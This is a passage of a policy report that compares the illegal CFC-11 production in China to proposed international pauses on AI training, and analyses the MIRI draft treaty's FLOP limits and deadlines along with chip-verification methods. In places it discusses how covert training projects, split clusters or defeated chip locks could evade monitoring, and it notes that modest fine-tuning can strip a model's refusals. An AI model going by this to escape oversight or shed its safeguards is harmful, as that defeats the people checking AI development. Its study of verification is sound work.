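Montzka and colleagues rejected this explanation because the bank's leak rate would have had to double over 15 years. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but emissions from demolition should have risen gradually, starting in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s. American emissions, however, fell between 2008 and 2014. Feng reports that the treaty's technical panel calculated that an annual release of 13,000 tonnes would be equivalent to scrapping 13 million large refrigerators.

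Better evidence came later, from gases that old foam doesn't contain. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process can also yield another banned refrigerant, CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did.

Much of the new CFC-11 also went into foam, where it will stay for years. Foam makers lose only 17 to 50% of the gas during blowing, so the air samples showed only part of what the illegal plants had made.

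### Tracing the plumes

NOAA's remote sites showed that emissions had risen, probably in eastern Asia, but not exactly where. Rigby and colleagues traced them in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Both stations are close enough to China for the wind to bring them distinct plumes of pollution. The team then ran computer models with weather data to work out where the plumes had come from, as they explained in Dialogue Earth.

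They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries, because the two stations are sensitive only to an area where about 35% of China's population lives.

### What the foam makers admitted

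On 25 June 2018, 40 days after the first study appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, announced that it had found illegal CFC-11 in wide production and use in China. It had asked companies in the foam industry, and 18 of the 21 that responded confirmed that they used CFC-11, according to Green Building Advisor (2018). The 18 were spread over ten provinces, and EIA calculated in *Blowing It* (2018) that use on the scale they described would explain most of the extra emissions. Laboratory tests that EIA later commissioned confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated.

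Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* summarizes the conversations. Several managers knew that CFC-11 was illegal but said it was cheaper and made better foam. One said that the legal substitute cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne. Another factory kept a stock of the substitute "just for show" during inspections, and one manager said that local officials telephoned to warn him before the city's inspectors arrived. The producers moved often to avoid being found. Fines for those caught ranged from about $750 to $150,000.

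These companies had received the stop order, understood it and refused to comply. Some had help from the local officials who were supposed to enforce the ban.

### China's response

In August 2018 a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the Guardian that officials had investigated 19 polyurethane manufacturers and a business cluster. They had found one firm using CFC-11, and six investigations were still open. They had also found two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning provinces. The authorities seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials at those two plants, Cooling Post reported. Officials then checked 1,172 companies in a national campaign and found CFC-11 in the materials of ten.

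In May 2019, just after Rigby and colleagues published, a center under China's environment ministry responded that the campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that the center said this made significant consumption in the country "impossible". China Daily reported that the center counted 14 cases involving CFC-11 from 2010 to mid-2018, in which the authorities had destroyed 84 tonnes. That is about 1% of the extra gas that eastern China was emitting in a single year.

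The campaign found CFC-11 at fewer than 1% of companies, while 86% of those that answered EIA admitted using it. EIA's sample was small and not random, so it can't show how common use was. But the inspectors arrived after months of international publicity, in an industry where some firms hid their stocks and got warnings of inspections. Production may also have fallen by then. The ministry's conclusion that large-scale use was impossible is much harder to accept, because the region's emissions later fell by more than any lawful activity there could explain.

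### The fall

Eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and slightly less than before the breach. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021), which attributes 60 ± 30% of the global decline to eastern China. Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the decline.

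They credit enforcement in China and elsewhere. The publicity probably kept the pressure on, but it may not have started the decline, because the carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 measurements suggest that production was already falling during 2017 and 2018, perhaps before anyone outside China had accused the factories. China's environment ministry had called for strict controls on ozone-depleting substances in January 2018, four months before the first study came out.

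### How long each step took

These intervals run from the start of 2013, but illegal production could have begun some months earlier or later. It must have begun before its effects were detectable in the air.

| Event | Date | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Global emissions begin to rise | About the start of 2013 | 0 |
| NOAA scientists raise the possibility of new emissions | Spring 2016 | 3.3 |
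| They publish evidence of unreported production | 16 May 2018 | 5.4 |
| EIA identifies Chinese foam makers as a source | 25 June 2018 | 5.5 |
| Rigby and colleagues locate emissions in eastern China | May 2019 | 6.4 |
| Emissions return to their earlier level | During 2019 | 6 to 7 |

The detection delay was therefore over three years if measured to the first suspicion, and over five if measured to publication. About two years passed between suspicion and publication, including a little over six months of journal review and production. Correction then took between 7 and 20 months. EIA found foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 only 40 days after publication, and could presumably have found them years earlier if anyone had thought to ask.

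### Why the treaty survived

The Montreal Protocol could tolerate a six-year breach because the harm built up slowly. A breach that long would have destroyed most ceasefires, and an AI pause would need to detect breaches within months. The extra emissions slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%, but the concentration of CFC-11 never stopped falling. Montzka and colleagues estimate that if the illegal production stays stopped, it will add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the future atmosphere, under 2.5% of the total from other gases. Continued production could have added 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

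The factories that cheated also gained little. Using CFC-11 saved $150 a tonne, so even 100,000 tonnes a year would have saved the whole foam industry about $15 million. No foam maker could use that to dominate its rivals, let alone threaten another country, and no government had a reason to respond by restarting its own CFC plants. The other parties could spend a year establishing the facts and pressing China to act, and they lost nothing by continuing to comply.

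Most of the damage will also reverse, though slowly. Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). But the gas now sealed in new foam will leak for decades unless someone recovers and destroys it.

### What nobody has established

Total illegal production is very uncertain. Montzka and colleagues estimate that it averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018 and added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank by 2020. The lower part of the range seems more likely, because developing countries together reported making less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1990s, when production was legal. The seizures in China account for a tiny fraction of even the lowest figure, so most of the plants that made the gas have never been publicly identified.

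No one has identified the other regions that contributed to the increase. Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of Shandong and Hebei, but regional emissions monitoring had serious gaps, and a similar group of factories elsewhere might not have been located. Ray Weiss, who helps run the network that includes Gosan, said in 2021 that the treaty's members were starting to expand measurements in key regions, according to the University of Bristol.

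In 2019 China told the other members that it would increase fines, and it set up testing laboratories and trained inspectors. That December UNEP (2019), the UN's environment program, reported that Chinese authorities knew their local environment bureaus still needed strengthening. Newer Chinese rules require companies that make, sell or use these substances to report quarterly and keep records for at least three years, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*. Reporting rules bind registered companies, but the factories that moved around to avoid inspectors were unregistered. Hu Jianxin of Peking University recommended controlling carbon tetrachloride instead, because even hidden plants need a supply of this raw material.

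## A draft treaty to halt AI training: who must stop, and by when

The most detailed draft treaty for halting AI development relies on the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, much as hidden CFC-11 plants still needed carbon tetrachloride. It would put nearly all of the world's AI chips under inspection and ban the largest *training runs*, the computations that produce a new model or improve an old one.

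### Proposals in December 2026

No government seems to have agreed to halt AI development. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, have agreed only to talk. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised to create a channel for reporting incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

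The two presidents met again on 19 November, still at odds over American restrictions on AI chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

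The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, goes much further. It would pause work on systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Because the pause would begin first, delays in staffing the department or writing the rules would prolong the pause, not the training. The bill is in committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

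The companies have proposed ways to slow down. On 30 November OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. It suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It did not say how to enforce them or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

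On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on 4 December that text prediction alone would make a poor limit. He argued that developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, to make it much more capable without improving its text prediction. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit on text prediction would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* explains.

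Both companies have also slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said it had done so at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Laboratories can evidently stop when they want to, but a treaty would have to stop the unwilling ones.

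### The limits in the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published the draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its Executive Council, at least at first, and a technical body would run the inspections. The numbers in the draft are the writers' best guesses and are open to negotiation.

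The training limits count FLOP, the arithmetic operations a training run performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than $10^{22}$ FLOP, but within the limits above | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site consent in writing |
| Less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

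The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The main limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$, many of them far less. Scher and colleagues want a margin because developers keep finding more efficient methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, $10^{24}$ FLOP in late 2028 would achieve what took $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ in late 2025.

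For the same reason, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The draft would also require any cluster of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could not avoid it by linking smaller clusters with fast cables, because the draft treats linked chips as one cluster.

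### When each duty begins

The draft has no article on entry into force. It does not say how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, or what their companies may do until then. That wait can be long. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect four years after it was signed. Some of the draft's deadlines count from entry into force. Other duties have no start date, so they presumably apply as soon as the treaty does.

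| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stop training runs above the limits | At once; the draft gives no grace period |
| Obtain approval for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP | At once |
| Halt AI chip production at plants without monitoring | At once |
| Stop prohibited research | At once, but the technical body must first define it |
| Move clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them | Within 120 days |
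| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | At least 14 days before each move |
| Open a suspected site to inspectors | Within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request |

The draft also mentions 12 hours, but only as an example of a limit on inspectors' travel time between an international airport and a cluster.

Several duties depend on a technical body that would hardly exist on the first day. Nobody could approve a medium-sized training run until that body had published its list of permitted methods. The clause on chip plants, read literally, would stop nearly all production of AI chips until monitors arrived. Both delays would cost industry money but would not undermine the treaty, because work would stop while officials got organized.

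Training runs already under way when the treaty takes effect are a harder case. If the earlier operations count toward the limit, a large run must stop at once. However, the draft classes any training of "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as further training of an existing model, so a developer could argue that a half-trained model is allowed another $10^{23}$ FLOP. The loophole is small, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s would use that up in about seven hours, but a sentence in the treaty could close it.

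The 120-day deadline is also optimistic. It covers every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, but according to an appendix on locating the chips, governments would need up to two years to find clusters with fewer than 100 chips, so even countries acting in good faith would probably miss the deadline. By that estimate, the implementation lag would be about two years plus the time taken to ratify the treaty.

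### What a cluster could do in 120 days

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses to define its capacity. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a training run achieves 40% of this. The number of seconds that $N$ chips need to perform $F$ operations is then

$$t = \frac{F}{N \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12}}.$$

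A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in just under three days. In 120 days it could perform $4.1 \times 10^{25}$, 41 times the limit.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | FLOP possible in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 1,000 | 29 days | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
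| 244 | 120 days | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 100 | 293 days | $4.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 16 | 5 years | $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with a less precise number format and 50% utilization. On their figures, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in 1.2 days. In 120 days, the same chips could perform about $10^{26}$ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

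A training ban that waited for the chip inventory would therefore fail. The draft avoids this by banning large runs immediately, but for up to four months other countries might have no register to check. A laboratory could finish a prohibited run in the first week and then declare all its chips honestly. The register would show where the chips were but not what they had been used for, and the finished model could be hidden on a few hard drives.

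The appendix tries to shorten this period by dealing with the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster in H100s | Registered by | Time for the smallest in the group to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, on the draft's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines work well for the smallest cluster in each group but are too late for the larger ones. A cluster of 9,000 H100s would have until Day 10, by which time it could have performed nearly eight times the permitted computation. To prevent this, governments would have to register everything above 1,000 H100s on Day 1 and everything above 100 by about Day 11. Registering the larger clusters on Day 1 might be possible with preparation, but meeting the Day 11 deadline seems doubtful because Scher and colleagues expect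 clusters of around 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

Their commentary on the treaty also describes a possible slower schedule, which would give clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s until Day 40 to stop. By then, the largest of these clusters could have done more than 300 times the computation the limit allows.

Even the faster schedule depends on work done beforehand. Governments would already need to have located the clusters above 1,000 H100s, trained inspectors and prepared secure buildings. Companies could install cameras and devices that limit the speed of connections between chips, so that on Day 1 inspectors would only have to check them. The treaty requires none of this preparation. Negotiators who wanted other countries to be able to verify the training ban from Day 1 would need to require the preparation in an earlier agreement, or delay the treaty's entry into force until it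 was complete.

### Who has to act

A developer can end a training run within minutes and lose little work, because software saves copies of the model during training. News of the treaty would also arrive quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, all of whom would presumably hear of the treaty on the day it took effect. Most of the delay would come from actors who doubted the treaty, misunderstood it or had equipment to move.

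| Actor | What it must do | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The American and Chinese governments | Pass laws, set up the technical body, supply inspectors | Legislation, and waiting for each other |
| Other governments | Find clusters at home and keep chips from countries outside the treaty | Reluctance to join, or few trained staff |
| AI laboratories | Stop runs above the limits and submit smaller ones for approval | Doubt that rivals have stopped |
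| Cloud operators | Stop customers' prohibited runs and admit monitors | Limited knowledge of what customers are computing |
| Other chip owners, such as universities and startups | Declare clusters and move the smaller ones | Ignorance of the rule, and a shortage of space in monitored facilities |
| Chip manufacturers | Accept monitors or halt production | Cost |
| Researchers | Stop work on prohibited topics | Unclear boundaries |

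Cloud operators rent out computing power, so the person running a job may be in a different country from the chips. The draft gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. It makes all three governments responsible for preventing prohibited research, which is sensible because otherwise each could leave enforcement to the others.

Owners would keep ownership of their chips. A large data center could stay in place and keep running existing AI services under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think locating the large sites could take days or weeks, but consolidating the chips could take longer because some facilities would need more space.

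Some owners would have good reason not to register their chips, because registering smuggled chips would mean admitting to having them. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips or subsidize the electricity of owners who cooperate, but an amnesty would probably help more.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would probably not accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

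### Stocking up before the deadline

Buyers have hurried to obtain chips before export controls took effect. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred manufacturers using American equipment from making chips designed by Huawei, a Chinese technology company, unless they had a license. It gave them 120 days to deliver chips already in production, and Huawei used that time to build up its stock.

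In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, partly because they feared tighter American controls. The new controls came that October. Demand for AI chips was booming anyway, so it's unclear how much of the order was stockpiling.

Extra chips would be less useful under the draft treaty than under an export control, because the treaty would cover chips people already owned. Extra chips would still help a country that later withdrew, so the draft lets the Executive Council cap how many AI chips are produced each year.

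Owners could also prepare by splitting up their clusters. The draft prohibits doing this to avoid the register, but the prohibition would not apply until the treaty took effect. Before then, the owner of 1,000 H100s could divide them among 63 sites, none with more than 16.

Trained models are probably the most valuable thing to stockpile. A laboratory that expected a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would want to finish its biggest runs before it took effect, much as generals in 1918 tried to take towns before 11 o'clock. Negotiators could reduce the rush by applying the training ban provisionally from signature and ordering owners to leave their clusters intact from the same day. Governments might find this hard to enforce before their legislatures had voted, but it would be better than giving laboratories a year's notice.

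### Adoption in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that governments won't adopt the whole treaty soon, so they sketch a hypothetical route in six stages, without dates:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and notify each other of major training runs.
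3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, with the safeguards they have developed.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create belongs roughly to the second stage. Neither government has announced that it will share data center locations or give notice of training runs.

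This gradual approach would address the worst weakness of the 120-day deadline, since the two countries could have a working register before the ban began. But the training limit would begin only in the fourth stage, so developers could train larger models throughout the first three. They would also see from each step that a ban was getting closer. A limit set just above the largest existing models could begin much earlier, even with rough verification, because nobody would have to give up a model or cut back to smaller training runs.

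### What a stop order cannot recall

Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. They expect many of these models to be openly available for download, and accept that a treaty could not stop people from using the downloadable ones.

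The Sanders bill would let the new department order an AI system disconnected or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Such an order would work for a service running in a company's data center, but not for copies on the computers of people the department couldn't identify.

The draft instead tries to prevent large modifications of released models through its $10^{23}$ limit on further training. Smaller changes would remain easy. On the draft's figures, sixteen H100s could perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, and nobody would have to declare those chips or get approval for training on that scale. That much training is more than enough to remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

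Minesweepers could clear the North Sea in 1919 because the mines were physical objects in a known area, but no one can find and remove every copy of a downloaded model. Those copies never wear out, although they gain little ability unless someone trains them further or finds better ways to use them. The strongest weights released before a pause therefore set the minimum AI capability available to anyone during it. If a developer publishes a better model while governments are still ratifying the treaty, that minimum rises permanently. A stop order for weight releases may be even more urgent than one for training, since inspectors can still find and shut down a hidden cluster later.

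The training ban also wouldn't make laboratories delete their unreleased models or the saved copies of interrupted runs, so a laboratory whose country left the treaty could resume training where it had stopped. Researchers would still remember what they had learned.

### Licenses that expire

Governments could rely less on stop orders if chips needed licenses that expire unless renewed. Iran could similarly have given its commanders permission to fire that expired unless renewed.

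In a simple version, each chip would contain a tamper-resistant lock that accepts digitally signed permits. The owner would have to load a new permit at regular intervals, and without one the chip would shut down or run very slowly. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which several countries must approve the permits. If one country withdrew from the treaty, the others could disable its chips by refusing to approve new permits. They mention this as an option but do not include it in the treaty.

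The permit would have to expire quickly. On the 40% assumption, a cluster of 10,000 H100s with a new 30-day permit could perform about $10^{25}$ operations before it expired, ten times the limit. To keep the total under $10^{24}$, the permit would have to last less than three days for that cluster and less than seven hours for one of 100,000 H100s. With permits that short, a brief fault at the licensing office could shut down every service that depended on the chips, perhaps including some in hospitals.

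Permits could instead allow a fixed number of operations, or restrict the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections could prevent training while leaving existing services available. New training methods might remove that difference, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

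Today's chips don't have these locks. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, which estimated that developing locks able to resist covert tampering by governments would take two to five years. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Manufacturing new chips with the locks would take longer still, although Scher and colleagues hope technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where those chips were. A software update would be quicker, but owners could refuse it, and a government could probably defeat it.

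Licensing would also give whoever issued the permits a great deal of power. If both the United States and China had to approve each permit, either could shut down the other's data centers, or a third country's, during an unrelated trade dispute. If one approval were enough, each country could keep licensing its own data centers after breaking the treaty. Requiring approval from, say, three of five countries would reduce both problems, but the five would have to trust one another's judgment. Hackers could also issue permits if they stole the signing keys.

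A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to rely on stop orders, backed by inspectors or by switching chips off. Licenses would be worth developing anyway, because a pause might last for decades and most AI chips are replaced after a few years.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have stopped dangerous research quickly at least once. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and combining DNA from tumor viruses with DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Researchers seem to have widely observed the pause, although no law required it and no inspectors checked.

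The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own research. That pause had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The technique was new, and few laboratories had mastered it. Several of those who asked for the pause were leaders in the field, so many who had to stop already agreed. They were also delaying experiments for months, and billions of dollars did not depend on the outcome.

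The example does support one of the draft's more modest suggestions, to begin by restricting the publication and funding of research. Most scientists want to work openly and keep their jobs, so many would stop prohibited work if journals and funders rejected it, even before a government had drawn up a list of offenses. These restrictions would not stop a company that pays its own researchers and keeps its results secret.

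### Objections to the draft

The draft's most important technical assumption has become doubtful. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence without further training, so they let existing services continue and concentrated on training. They also warned that if AI could automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control the use of existing models as well. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing limits because of AI's role in building its successors. A treaty adopted now would need rules for what existing models may work on, and inspectors would find those much harder to check than a limit on training.

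The FLOP limits are also a crude measure of danger, as Scher and colleagues admit. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Kaplan's main objection to OpenAI's measure is weaker here because the draft counts reinforcement learning as training. A developer can also estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, whereas perplexity is known for certain only once the model exists, which is too late to limit the most dangerous models.

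The research ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to defend. Scientists can count chips, but they can't always tell whether an idea will make general-purpose AI more powerful. In the United States, the ban would raise free speech questions that the courts have not settled even for nuclear secrets. Enforcement would also be uneven, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach to AI unnoticed. But without any research limits, the computation needed to train powerful AI would keep falling until no limit on chips was strict enough.

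Critics also worry about authoritarian abuse, since governments would track researchers and concentrate computing power in sites they could watch. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever builds a controllable superintelligence first could gain unmatched power. They may be right, but only if superintelligence is close and a small group could control it. Someone who doubts either condition will see little benefit in return for the new surveillance powers.

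Amodei has given three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. The draft addresses the concern about authoritarian states by including China and denying chips to countries that stay out, though this works only if each side can catch the other cheating. It would preserve the benefits of existing models but give up those of better ones, possibly for decades. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on whether developers can make the technology safe. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and a better timetable would not settle their disagreement with Amodei.

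Enforcement could itself be dangerous. As a last resort, the draft authorizes cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes to stop a country from developing superintelligence, and it calls on the other parties not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would deter violations. But a nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to accept an airstrike on its data centers just because it had signed such a clause. The Executive Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

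The rules on withdrawal have a similar weakness. A country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving because it thought its rivals were cheating would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first.

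## Verifying a US–China AI pause: how much delay it could survive

A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have less reason to leave a pause if it could check. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a deal called Plan A that is designed around such checks. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends the plan but does not expect governments to follow it.

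In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan A, companies in several countries at first keep improving AI slowly and publish all their research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would instead start by banning large training runs. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, dates the start of the pause to 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Until the pause ends in 2040, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers can train models only in audited clusters.

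Plan A also calls for "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapsed. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each government might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

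### Finding the chips

UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organization's scientific advisers, recommends checking computing power because frontier AI depends on it. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. The main methods differ in how soon they could start:

| Method | What it can miss | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Smuggled chips and false accounts | Within months, if manufacturers and buyers cooperate |
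| Power and satellite data | Small or disguised sites, and what a known site is computing | Now |
| Inspections | Sites nobody has declared or found | Now, if governments allow access |
| Location signals from chips | Chips without the feature, or with stolen keys | Soon in weak forms; tamper-resistant versions later |
| Workload checks | Prohibited work disguised as permitted work | Mostly after years of development |
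| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Now, though legal protection may take longer |

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records give a starting count. Under Plan A, the two countries would trace chips through these records and audit them jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips.

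The missing 1.5% could still matter. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is three million. Plan A assumes a covert project would have about 500,000, enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under an hour and a half.

They argue that such a project would fall behind because the open projects would have hundreds of times as much computing power. That is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but during the pause even a slow covert project could gain on them. The authors are very confident that no covert project would exist by 2040 in their scenario, but the pause begins five years earlier. *Additional research for Plan A* describes their modeling of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

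Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers messages from servers at known places, and the response time sets a maximum distance from each server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require such a tool at some cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays affect the estimate. That accuracy would usually be enough to tell which country a chip was in, but not to distinguish a monitored data center from a secret one across town.

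Governments can look for secret sites without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and measure heat, and electricity records can show unexplained demand. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls these methods "national technical means" and lists them separately from methods that need access to sites or agreements about hardware.

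At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Newer chips would need less power for the same work. Plan A considers a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. Such a project might take its power directly from the turbines and so never appear in grid records. A site with 5,000 chips would need only about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

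Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore think inspectors should mainly track chips from the factory rather than search for hidden buildings. Outsiders would have trouble counting the chips from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 of the largest systems, which it estimated were only 10–20% of them.

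### Finding out what the chips are doing

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centers to count chips and install cameras. If a pause required data centers to shut down completely, this might be enough. An idle site uses little power and gives off little heat, so satellites could help confirm that it was off.

Most pause proposals would let data centers keep running existing AI services, which is much harder to check. Training and serving customers can both keep the chips busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use power consumption to distinguish the two if a government was trying to fool them.

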